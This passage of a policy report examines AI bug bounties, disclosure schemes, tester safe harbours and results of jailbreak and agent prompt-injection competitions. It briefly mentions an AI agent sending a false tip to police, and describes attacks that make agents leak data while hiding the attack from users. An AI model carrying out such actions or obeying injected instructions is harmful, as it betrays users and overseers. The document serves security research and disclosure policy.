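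An independent investigator with legal powers could have asked the questions that METR had to leave out. Kara says that the voluntary investigations found concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open. The Decoder reports that METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in more depth. Such investigations would be expensive, since even METR's narrow one took three specialists, hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing credits and substantial help from OpenAI's staff. An investigator with legal powers might also get more documents but fewer helpful explanations, because employees who fear a penalty tend to answer only what they have to.

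Investigators would also handle details that are dangerous to publish or commercially valuable. A full report on the Medicare incident could have shown other attackers how to enter the portal, and OpenAI removed parts of METR's report to protect its intellectual property. These concerns are a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but a weak reason not to investigate. An investigator could give the complete findings to the victim and the regulator, send other developers the parts they need, and publish a version without the details of the attack.

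Safe harbours for companies that report incidents are the most contentious proposal, and whether they are justified depends largely on what they protect companies from. A government could promise not to use a company's report as evidence against it, but still act on anything it learned elsewhere. American aviation regulators go further and waive some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. A similar waiver would be much harder to justify for an AI developer that had ignored warnings, because the company could escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting the incident, while the victims would still suffer the harm.

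Protecting only the report, and not the underlying logs, avoids most of this problem. Victims would need the logs to bring a claim, and the developer often holds the only copy, so Kara's recommendation on preserving data is an important condition for a fair safe harbour. The protection should also depend on how quickly the developer discloses the incident. OpenAI would then have had a reason to warn Services Australia in August, because it would have lost the protection by waiting until September.

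Even a well-designed safe harbour might change less than its supporters hope, because fear of legal penalties is not the only reason companies keep quiet. They also want to avoid bad publicity, or don't think an event matters. Google's stated reasons for not publishing the Gemini intrusions concerned the lack of damage, so legal protection would not have addressed them. A pilot would show whether companies with the protection reported sooner and in more detail than before.

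## How a bug bounty for model behaviour is run

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find faults before they cause incidents. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and the leading AI developers now run them too. But bounties suit a model's behaviour less well than a program's code, and many of the more unusual rules in AI bounties are meant to address this.

### From faulty code to bad behaviour

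Anthropic's public bounty for security holes is a typical software bounty. It runs on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. Under the policy that Anthropic published in May 2026, a successful report goes through six stages:

1. Scope: the researcher checks that Anthropic pays for this kind of flaw. It doesn't pay for tricking its employees, for example.
2. Report: the researcher submits the flaw with steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration.
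3. Triage: Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and checks whether the flaw is real and new.
4. Fix: engineers repair the fault or limit the damage it can do.
5. Payment: the first person to send a reproducible report gets the reward. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn one reward between them.
6. Disclosure: the researcher may publish the flaw once Anthropic has agreed to the timing in writing.

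Behavioural flaws can be hard to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a model can respond differently to the same input even if the model and its settings haven't changed. If staff try a reported input and don't see the behaviour, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the behaviour is rare. If it occurs in one try in a hundred, someone who tries the input 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Developers also keep adjusting their models, so a flaw can disappear and come back.

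In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems. An attack that uses text to take control of a user's agent qualifies only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time. This keeps triage quick, because a tester who tries such an attack five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. But the rule excludes some serious flaws, since an attack that works once in a hundred tries would still succeed about 10,000 times against a million users.

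Severity is also harder to judge. For security flaws, it depends mainly on what an attacker could do. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it exposes another user's data without that user clicking on anything, and as important if a click is needed. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content such as hate speech or biased output. It decides only whether to investigate, based on factors such as how detailed the response is and whether the information is available elsewhere.

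Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for *jailbreaks* that unlock help with hacking. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. Anthropic scores each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it.

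A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Finding it today would score 0 because every scanner detects it. Severity therefore depends on the date as well as the behaviour, and triagers who disagree about what attackers can already do will give different scores. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale.

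Fixing a behaviour can take much longer than fixing code. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google's safety teams address content problems with long-term training across a whole model. A developer can add a filter sooner, but it may stop only the reported wording. Google has suggested that any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks.

This makes the rule about duplicates hard to apply. Two reports about code usually describe the same flaw if one repair fixes both. But if two differently worded jailbreaks both work and nobody knows how to fix either, it is unclear whether the second researcher has found anything new.

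One flaw can also affect several companies, because developers train models in similar ways and many products run on another company's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers who find a shared vulnerability to report it separately to every organisation affected. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but a user who sees the Copilot assistant misbehave may not know whether the fault is in the model or in the software around it.

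### Deciding what counts as success

The biology bounties avoid some of these problems by setting a fixed test. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many forbidden requests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find a single prompt that would get a model to answer five biosafety questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Triagers can run the prompt and grade five answers, which is much easier than deciding how serious a behaviour is.

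OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and the same top prize of $25,000. Getting answers to all ten is stronger evidence that a jailbreak is universal than getting answers to five. If a prompt has an 80 per cent chance of getting an answer to each question, and the results are independent, it will get all five answers 33 per cent of the time and all ten 11 per cent of the time. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one question is likely to help with the next.

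Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also uses a set of harmful biological questions, but pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. This sliding scale gives researchers a reason to submit jailbreaks that only partly work. OpenAI may also pay for partial success, at its discretion. Anthropic's grading rubric is internal, and the company alone decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough to count.

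In bounties for agents, a successful attack usually gets the agent to do something harmful. OpenAI pays for attacks that make a user's agent leak sensitive information, and for forbidden actions that agents take on OpenAI's own website at scale. It also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. This category is the closest any of these bounties comes to covering control incidents.

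### Who may take part and what they may publish

Security bounties are open to most people, although Anthropic excludes residents of countries under US sanctions. The biology bounties are private. Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also selects its participants, and gives them free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards. OpenAI made its biology programme permanent in July and doubled the top prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

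Companies have good reason to select participants, who receive the harmful questions and, if they succeed, dangerous answers. The disadvantage is that each company chooses who tests it. Talented amateurs may have trouble being admitted, although amateurs have found many flaws in ordinary software.

The confidentiality rules are strict. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they took part, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may use or publish their data indefinitely. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

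Keeping a working biology jailbreak secret is clearly sensible. But if the method stays secret, it is harder to justify hiding that a safeguard failed or how long it took to fix. Without this information, the public can't tell whether a safeguard with no known failures is strong or whether everyone who broke it signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Google's approach to disclosure, which it summarises as "we buy bugs, not silence", is much more open. Researchers must give the company time to fix a flaw if they want a reward, but Google doesn't try to control what they disclose. Anthropic also supports publication in its security bounty policy, but it asks researchers to wait for written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it.

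Researchers also depend on the company's word about duplicates. Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about one type of flaw in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. Microsoft generally doesn't pay for reports about a category of vulnerability if it is already investigating broad mitigations. These rules avoid the waste of paying 50 people for reporting one known problem, but a researcher can't check what the company already knew, and a broadly defined category could include almost any new finding.

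### The standing programmes compared

The largest rewards are for conventional security holes. OpenAI raised its maximum for exceptional critical findings in November, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The safety bounty's maximum was $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, so the top security reward is about 23 times as large. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for some security holes but no more than $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses. It cuts any of these rewards to a tenth if the report is incomplete.

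This difference is partly justified, because a serious security hole can expose every customer at once and criminals will pay for it. But a researcher skilled at both kinds of work has a strong financial reason to look for security holes instead.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules Google set in October 2025. Multipliers can raise the top award from $20,000 to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. In the table, the terms for Anthropic and for OpenAI's safety bounty date from March 2026.

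| Programme | Scope | Main exclusions | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security holes, such as access to data beyond a user's permissions | Safety problems that are not security holes, which go to the safety bounty | $172,000 with bonuses | Standard terms of Bugcrowd, the host, in the 2024 rules |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions | Jailbreaks, and content problems without a demonstrated safety or abuse impact | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty, with additions |
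| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed biosafety test, on GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | Other subjects | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to biological questions | Security holes, which have a separate bounty | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed jailbreaks |
| Google AI | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Publication after reasonable notice |
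| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws with a demonstrable effect on customers | Harmful content, prompt injections that affect only the attacker, flaws in OpenAI's model | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Coordinated disclosure |

Google's bug bounty excludes prompt injection in general, but a prompt injection attack that leaks a victim's data is within scope. Google seems to decide whether to pay based on the damage an attack does, whatever the method.

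### Why companies exclude most harmful output

Google has given the most detailed explanation for excluding jailbreaks. It argues that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its impact is hard to assess. It also argues that duplicates are hard to identify and that fixing every jailbreak may be impossible. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that a product's feedback function records the model's version and the context, which safety teams need to diagnose a behaviour.

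OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks despite the difficulty with duplicates and fixes, so those problems don't rule out a bounty. The companies handle them by choosing a narrow subject, using a fixed set of questions and grading the answers. This takes experts' time, so it is worthwhile only if a successful jailbreak would be very dangerous. It would be a poor way to handle a chatbot that uses rude language, an example OpenAI specifically excludes.

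The argument about the user's own session works for someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not if the user is the person at risk, as when someone's mental health worsens over months of conversation, or if the user uses the output to harm somebody else. The argument about feedback functions is more persuasive, since a report without the model's version may be useless. But users earn nothing for pressing a feedback button, so few will spend a week documenting a pattern of biased answers that way.

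The exclusions also affect reports about agents. Suppose a customer had watched Claude send the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's security bounty doesn't cover model responses, and its model safety bounty is for biological questions. The customer could have emailed Anthropic's address for safety issues, but there was no published reward for doing so. A report of a similar action by an OpenAI agent might have qualified for OpenAI's safety bounty. No bounty would have helped with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because outsiders had no access to it.

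Companies accept some reports that they don't normally pay for. Microsoft has an "AI derived harm" option in its reporting portal, and its list of content problems includes self-harm, false election information and unfair treatment of particular groups. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules sent researchers with model problems to an unpaid feedback form. Its newer safety bounty pays for some of these problems, and will consider others case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition helps triagers, but it could exclude the behaviours hardest to fix, such as those that require retraining.

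Independent contests can test several companies' models under the same rules, which no company's own bounty does. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies.

### Reporting flaws that bounties do not cover

In 2024 Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure* for AI. They adapted it from software security, where a researcher commonly reports a vulnerability privately, gives the company an agreed time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Their version also covers behaviour outside a model's intended use and design, whether or not it creates a security vulnerability.

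Under the proposal, a developer first publishes an extended model card, which describes what the model is for and how it should behave. A researcher who finds that the model departs from the card submits evidence, which the developer can partly check with automated tests. An independent panel settles disagreements. The scope can expand to include reported problems that the card didn't anticipate.

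This would suit flaws that appear only as a pattern. To show that a recruitment model disadvantages older applicants, for example, a researcher could submit the results for several hundred pairs of applications that differ only in age. Variation in the model's answers wouldn't matter, because the flaw is a difference in average results. The panel would also have a say in whether a flaw is real, which in most bounties the company decides alone.

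Researchers have little to hold a developer to if it promises little in its model card. Expanding the scope after a report reduces this problem, but developers would still benefit from writing vague cards.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes three proposals. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for testers. A shared disclosure centre would pass reports to everyone affected.

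The standard report would describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identify the system, its version and the policy the behaviour violates. This would give developers much of the information that Google finds missing from bounty reports. It would also make reports to different companies easier to compare.

The shared centre would help most with flaws that affect several models. Suppose a researcher finds that one prompt makes four companies' models give dangerous medical advice. Now, the researcher may have to file four reports under four sets of rules, and the first company to fix the problem might allow publication while the other three models are still vulnerable. A centre could send one report to all four companies and agree on a single publication date with them. It could also warn firms the researcher doesn't know about, such as a start-up with a health app built on one of the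 models.

No major developer is known to have adopted the standard report, and there is no sign of a shared centre that distributes reports about model behaviour to all major developers. The draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks is a step towards common standards, but it covers only one kind of flaw and does not specify who should receive a report.

Criminals and foreign governments would also want to break into a shared centre, because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, some of which might remain unfixed for months. Publication deadlines are also harder to set than in software, where a 90-day deadline puts useful pressure on a company that could write a patch in a week. If fixing a flaw requires retraining the model, publishing the details after 90 days might mainly help attackers. The centre could instead describe the failure without publishing the prompt, which would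 warn users but give outside researchers less to check.

The number of reports is also a concern, as SecurityWeek reports that widely available AI tools have already caused a surge in vulnerability reports. Anthropic requires researchers to validate their findings and may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. A shared centre that forwarded everything would send each false report to several companies. To prevent this, it would need funding for its own triage staff.

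### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for bad behaviour often breaks the company's terms of service, because the tester has to request things that the terms forbid. The company could then sue the tester or close the account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a legal safe harbour, which would shield good-faith research from some liability, and a technical one, which would protect researchers from penalties under the terms, such as account suspension. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm.

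Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection at the time, and that companies' policies often discouraged outside testing. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised work.

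CyberScoop compares this with a US Justice Department policy from four years earlier, under which prosecutors don't bring criminal charges for good-faith security research using the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing or closing an account. It is also unclear whether testing a chatbot for biased answers counts as security research.

HackerOne's standard goes further, but it protects a researcher only if the company has adopted it. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. The standard also covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so someone testing Copilot might need protection from both Microsoft and OpenAI.

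Companies differ in the legal protection they promise testers. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. The company still invites people to email it about jailbreaks, so someone who does so without joining its private bounty has no clear protection under that policy. In 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model problems, even though it didn't normally pay for reports of them. It would be sensible for other companies to do the same, because protecting testers costs much less than rewarding every finding.

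Under a broad safe harbour, people who misuse a model may claim they were testing it. Automated systems that suspend suspicious accounts can't reliably distinguish this misuse from real testing. Companies could let researchers register in advance, but this would exclude people who find a flaw by accident. They could also let researchers appeal a suspension, which is fairer to newcomers but may interrupt their work for weeks.

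Anthropic reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrass the company depends on its judgement of their motives. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed could decide disputed cases. But even an honest tester can produce dangerous text about biological weapons, so the companies have a good case for continuing to approve testers in advance for that work.

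## What bounties and public challenges have found

Companies and governments have paid large groups of outsiders to attack AI systems, and the organisers of several of these events have published detailed results, which show that outsiders find flaws that developers missed. When nobody finds a flaw, the results are much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

### Early bounties for bias

Miles Brundage and many co-authors wrote in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that people outside an AI company had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for bias and safety problems. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties".

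Twitter ran the first bias bounty in the summer of 2021, on the software that cropped photographs in users' feeds. *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* (Kayser-Bril) describes a user's test in which the software repeatedly cut out Barack Obama and kept a white politician. Twitter's own study confirmed that the software treated groups unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing most photographs uncropped on phones. It then published the code and gave anyone a week to find other biases.

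The winner of Twitter's bias bounty contest altered faces, measured how the cropping software's response changed, and found that it favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces. Other entrants found that it tended to ignore people with white hair and favoured English text over Arabic. The contest revealed biases against groups that Twitter's study had not covered, but it did not lead to the main fix, because Twitter had already begun to abandon automatic cropping. Twitter said in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that it would use the contest's scoring system in its own risk assessments.

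In 2022, researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies harm caused by AI, published a report on whether bounties could work for such harm, drawing on interviews, earlier research and the Twitter case. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Bug bounties to expose and prevent algorithmic harms*, they thought bounties could help people discover, disclose and reduce these harms, provided that a diverse community takes part. Two of the researchers, Francois and Costanza-Chock (2022), also gave a talk on the subject, titled *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*.

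Later events have mostly tested language models, and more recently agents.

| Event | Participants | Prizes paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter image cropping, 2021 | More than 30 entries | $7,000 | Several new biases |
| OLMo bounty at DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | $7,400 | 200 reports |
| Anthropic's private bounty, published January 2025 | 183 active | $95,000 | No universal jailbreak |
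| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | $55,000 | One universal jailbreak |
| Agent competition with the UK AI Security Institute, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, published March 2026 | 464 | $40,000 | 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts |

### The OLMo bounty

At DEF CON 2024, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, the Allen Institute for AI offered its language model OLMo as a target in a live trial of the coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. The organisers wrote a deliberately over-ambitious model card, and participants earned money by proving that OLMo didn't meet its claims. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, well supported by evidence and inconsistent with the card.

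McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *To Err is AI* that the panel sent most reports back. Participants used to software security typically submitted one prompt that produced one bad answer, which doesn't establish a pattern in a model whose answers vary. The panel therefore created two rewards, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. So many jailbreaks then arrived that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

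One security engineer started with single jailbreaks and learned to document general failures. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the total paid.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card could be read as supporting that use, and the institute changed it to rule this out. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed invented case law. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer in a hurry is unlikely to read a model card. The panel made a more practical discovery while processing reports, when it noticed that OLMo's safety filter was set up more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted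 the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer.

### Two tests of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a user's requests and a model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports on a private bounty for jailbreaking a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak that worked on all ten would earn up to $15,000, and partial successes earned less.

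Participants submitted 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype filter refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use in a product. One report had at first looked like a complete success because a programming error let through a short stretch of text after the filter had detected a problem. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the filters, which is fair for a study of filters, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

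In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model with this type of protection answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses.

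*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic changed afterwards. Further testing had shown that filters could miss harmful answers when they checked them without the questions, so the company built a filter that checks both together. It then made the system cheaper to run and tested each version with another round of attacks. The table counts "high-risk" flaws, meaning jailbreaks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

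| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, and the production version refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. But the numbers are so small that if the oldest and newest versions were equally easy to break, the newest would still compare this well with the oldest about 15 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment rules between some rounds.

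### Competitions to attack agents

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, jointly ran the 2025 agent competition. Participants tried to make agents break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They didn't know which of 22 models they were attacking. Software judged the attempts, and the institute's staff decided appeals.

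Participants successfully attacked every model many times. Gray Swan (2025) reports that attempts succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.5 per cent of the time against the least resistant, Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), prompt injections worked almost five times as often as direct requests, and larger or more capable models were not consistently safer. The sponsoring developers received the attacks on all the models, and the organisers turned 4,700 of them into a test for future models. It is hard to trace which later improvements, if any, came from this.

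The next competition covered only prompt injection. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful, and generally also had to keep its answer to the user from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers with the same skills would probably succeed less often.

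Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A flaw found in a well-defended model is therefore a useful warning to other companies, which supports the idea of a shared disclosure centre.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these competitions. Gray Swan now runs its prompt injection contest every few months, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between January and August 2026. Gray Swan's largest contest, with $300,000 in prizes, was due to release its last new scenarios by 2 November, according to Kahn. There was no sign of published results by early December.

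### What a result can prove

A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists. If everyone fails, the result only limits how easy success can be. Suppose that participants attack a system for 3,000 hours without success, and that successes would otherwise occur at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none is then:

e^(−3,000r)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5 per cent. A higher rate would make 3,000 hours without a success even less likely. Solving the equation gives:

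r = ln(20) / 3,000 ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 success per 1,000 hours

Anthropic's private bounty roughly fits this example. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, which would lower the bound to about one success per 1,600 hours. That estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and could be too high. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which is consistent with either bound.

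An upper bound of one success per 1,000 hours is not very reassuring, because ten people working full-time would put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. To lower the bound to one per 100,000 hours, bounty participants would need to work for a total of about 300,000 hours without a success.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally likely to produce a success. In the public challenge, all four people or teams who finished did so in the last two days, which suggests that people learn as they go. Success may also depend more on who takes part than on how long they spend. If we count people instead of hours, zero successes among 183 participants gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on the share who could succeed, or one person in 60. If the true share were that high, about 16 in a thousand similar people could break the system.

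All of these bounds assume that future attackers will resemble the participants, but direct evidence suggests they may not. Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer every question in detail. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Automated attackers are a growing problem for this assumption. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and tested it on a copy of Gray Swan's competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, and people in 13 per cent. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its products, and that on the company's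 hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. A bound based on human effort is a poor guide to what an attacker with a comparable tool could do.

FAR.AI, an AI security research non-profit, measures cost instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. In July, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search cost over $14,200 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. Cost is easier than hours to compare with a criminal group's budget, and it covers automated attacks. But FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so an attacker with a new idea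 might spend much less.

### Why new participants matter, and what to pay them

Running a bounty for longer brings diminishing returns. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of software bounties by Maillart and colleagues, cites an old finding that the time needed to make software reliable doubles each time the target failure rate is halved. Someone with enough resources can always find another flaw.

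New participants help because each person tends to try their best ideas first. Suppose a tester has a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw in the first ten hours, and a 1 per cent chance in each ten hours after that. Ten people working 100 hours each would have a 76 per cent chance of finding it, while a hundred people working ten hours each would have a 99 per cent chance for the same total effort. The advantage shrinks if the newcomers all know the same tricks, so recruiting people from different fields should help more than recruiting similar ones.

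In the results of Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these families each came from a single participant. If those four people hadn't taken part, the others might not have found the same attacks even with more time.

Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. The company now runs beginners' challenges to train more people.

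Rewards have to rise as flaws become rarer, because testers weigh the prize against the time it will probably take to win it. If testers want $50 an hour, the reward must be at least $5,000 for a flaw that takes 100 hours to find on average, and at least $50,000 (the top prize in OpenAI's biology bounty) for one that takes 1,000 hours. In practice it should be higher, since most people will find nothing and many dislike that risk. Anthropic's private bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour on average, and its public challenge paid about $15, with all of the money going to the four winners.

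A developer can't keep raising the reward forever. Testers can move to a newer programme where easy flaws remain, and at some point hiring specialists is cheaper. Which discoveries earn money also matters. In the 2025 agent competition, the top five participants tied on 924 successes each, presumably the maximum, so the ranking depended on speed. In the later competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, because the models stayed the same and people could reuse what worked. Organisers who want new flaws should pay much more for the first example of a method than for the fiftieth.

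### Underpaid work

Kayser-Bril points out that Twitter's $7,000 in prize money was roughly two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and that about 25 entrants got nothing. A Twitter employee said the company would have taken a year to find the same biases. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens's broader study of bounty work, based on more than 40 interviews, warns of the risks of relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems, according to SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University.

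Even with larger prizes, most participants win nothing. In the 2025 agent competition, 161 people won money, or about 8 per cent of participants, and the top ten took almost a third of the prize money. The usual defence is that people take part voluntarily and gain other benefits, such as practice, a reputation or a job. The top ten also won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. This defence is reasonable for a contest that hobbyists enter for fun, but weaker if a company uses contests to replace paid testing.

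Organisers could pay a modest fee for documented effort as well as prizes for success. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it paid participants $50 for each survey about their hours. Fees would produce better records of failed attempts, which the upper bound depends on.

### Secret results

Outsiders can check little of what these events produce. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of their 8,648 successful attacks, and those 95 worked against an openly available model but not against the commercial ones. Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models from its results for the 2025 competition at their developers' request. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

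The organisers of the later competition did give the full set to British and American government institutes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains how the American institute, part of NIST, plans to use the data to improve its own security tests. Hiding the names of models is harder to justify than withholding attacks that still work. Some of the models were unreleased, so their developers had a reason to wait. But customers choosing between products need to know which one failed more often, and nobody can learn how to carry out an attack from its success rate.

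### Narrow targets and harm to groups

A bounty's findings depend on which systems it covers and which results it rewards. Kayser-Bril complains that Twitter opened up a fairly unimportant algorithm and kept closed the ones that select posts and advertisements. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

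Anthropic paid for partial successes in the private bounty, so it spent $95,000 even though no one won the main prize. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because, they argue, making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60 per cent at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6 per cent. They call their mathematical model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, since an attacker could get the missing steps from a textbook or an AI model with weaker safeguards.

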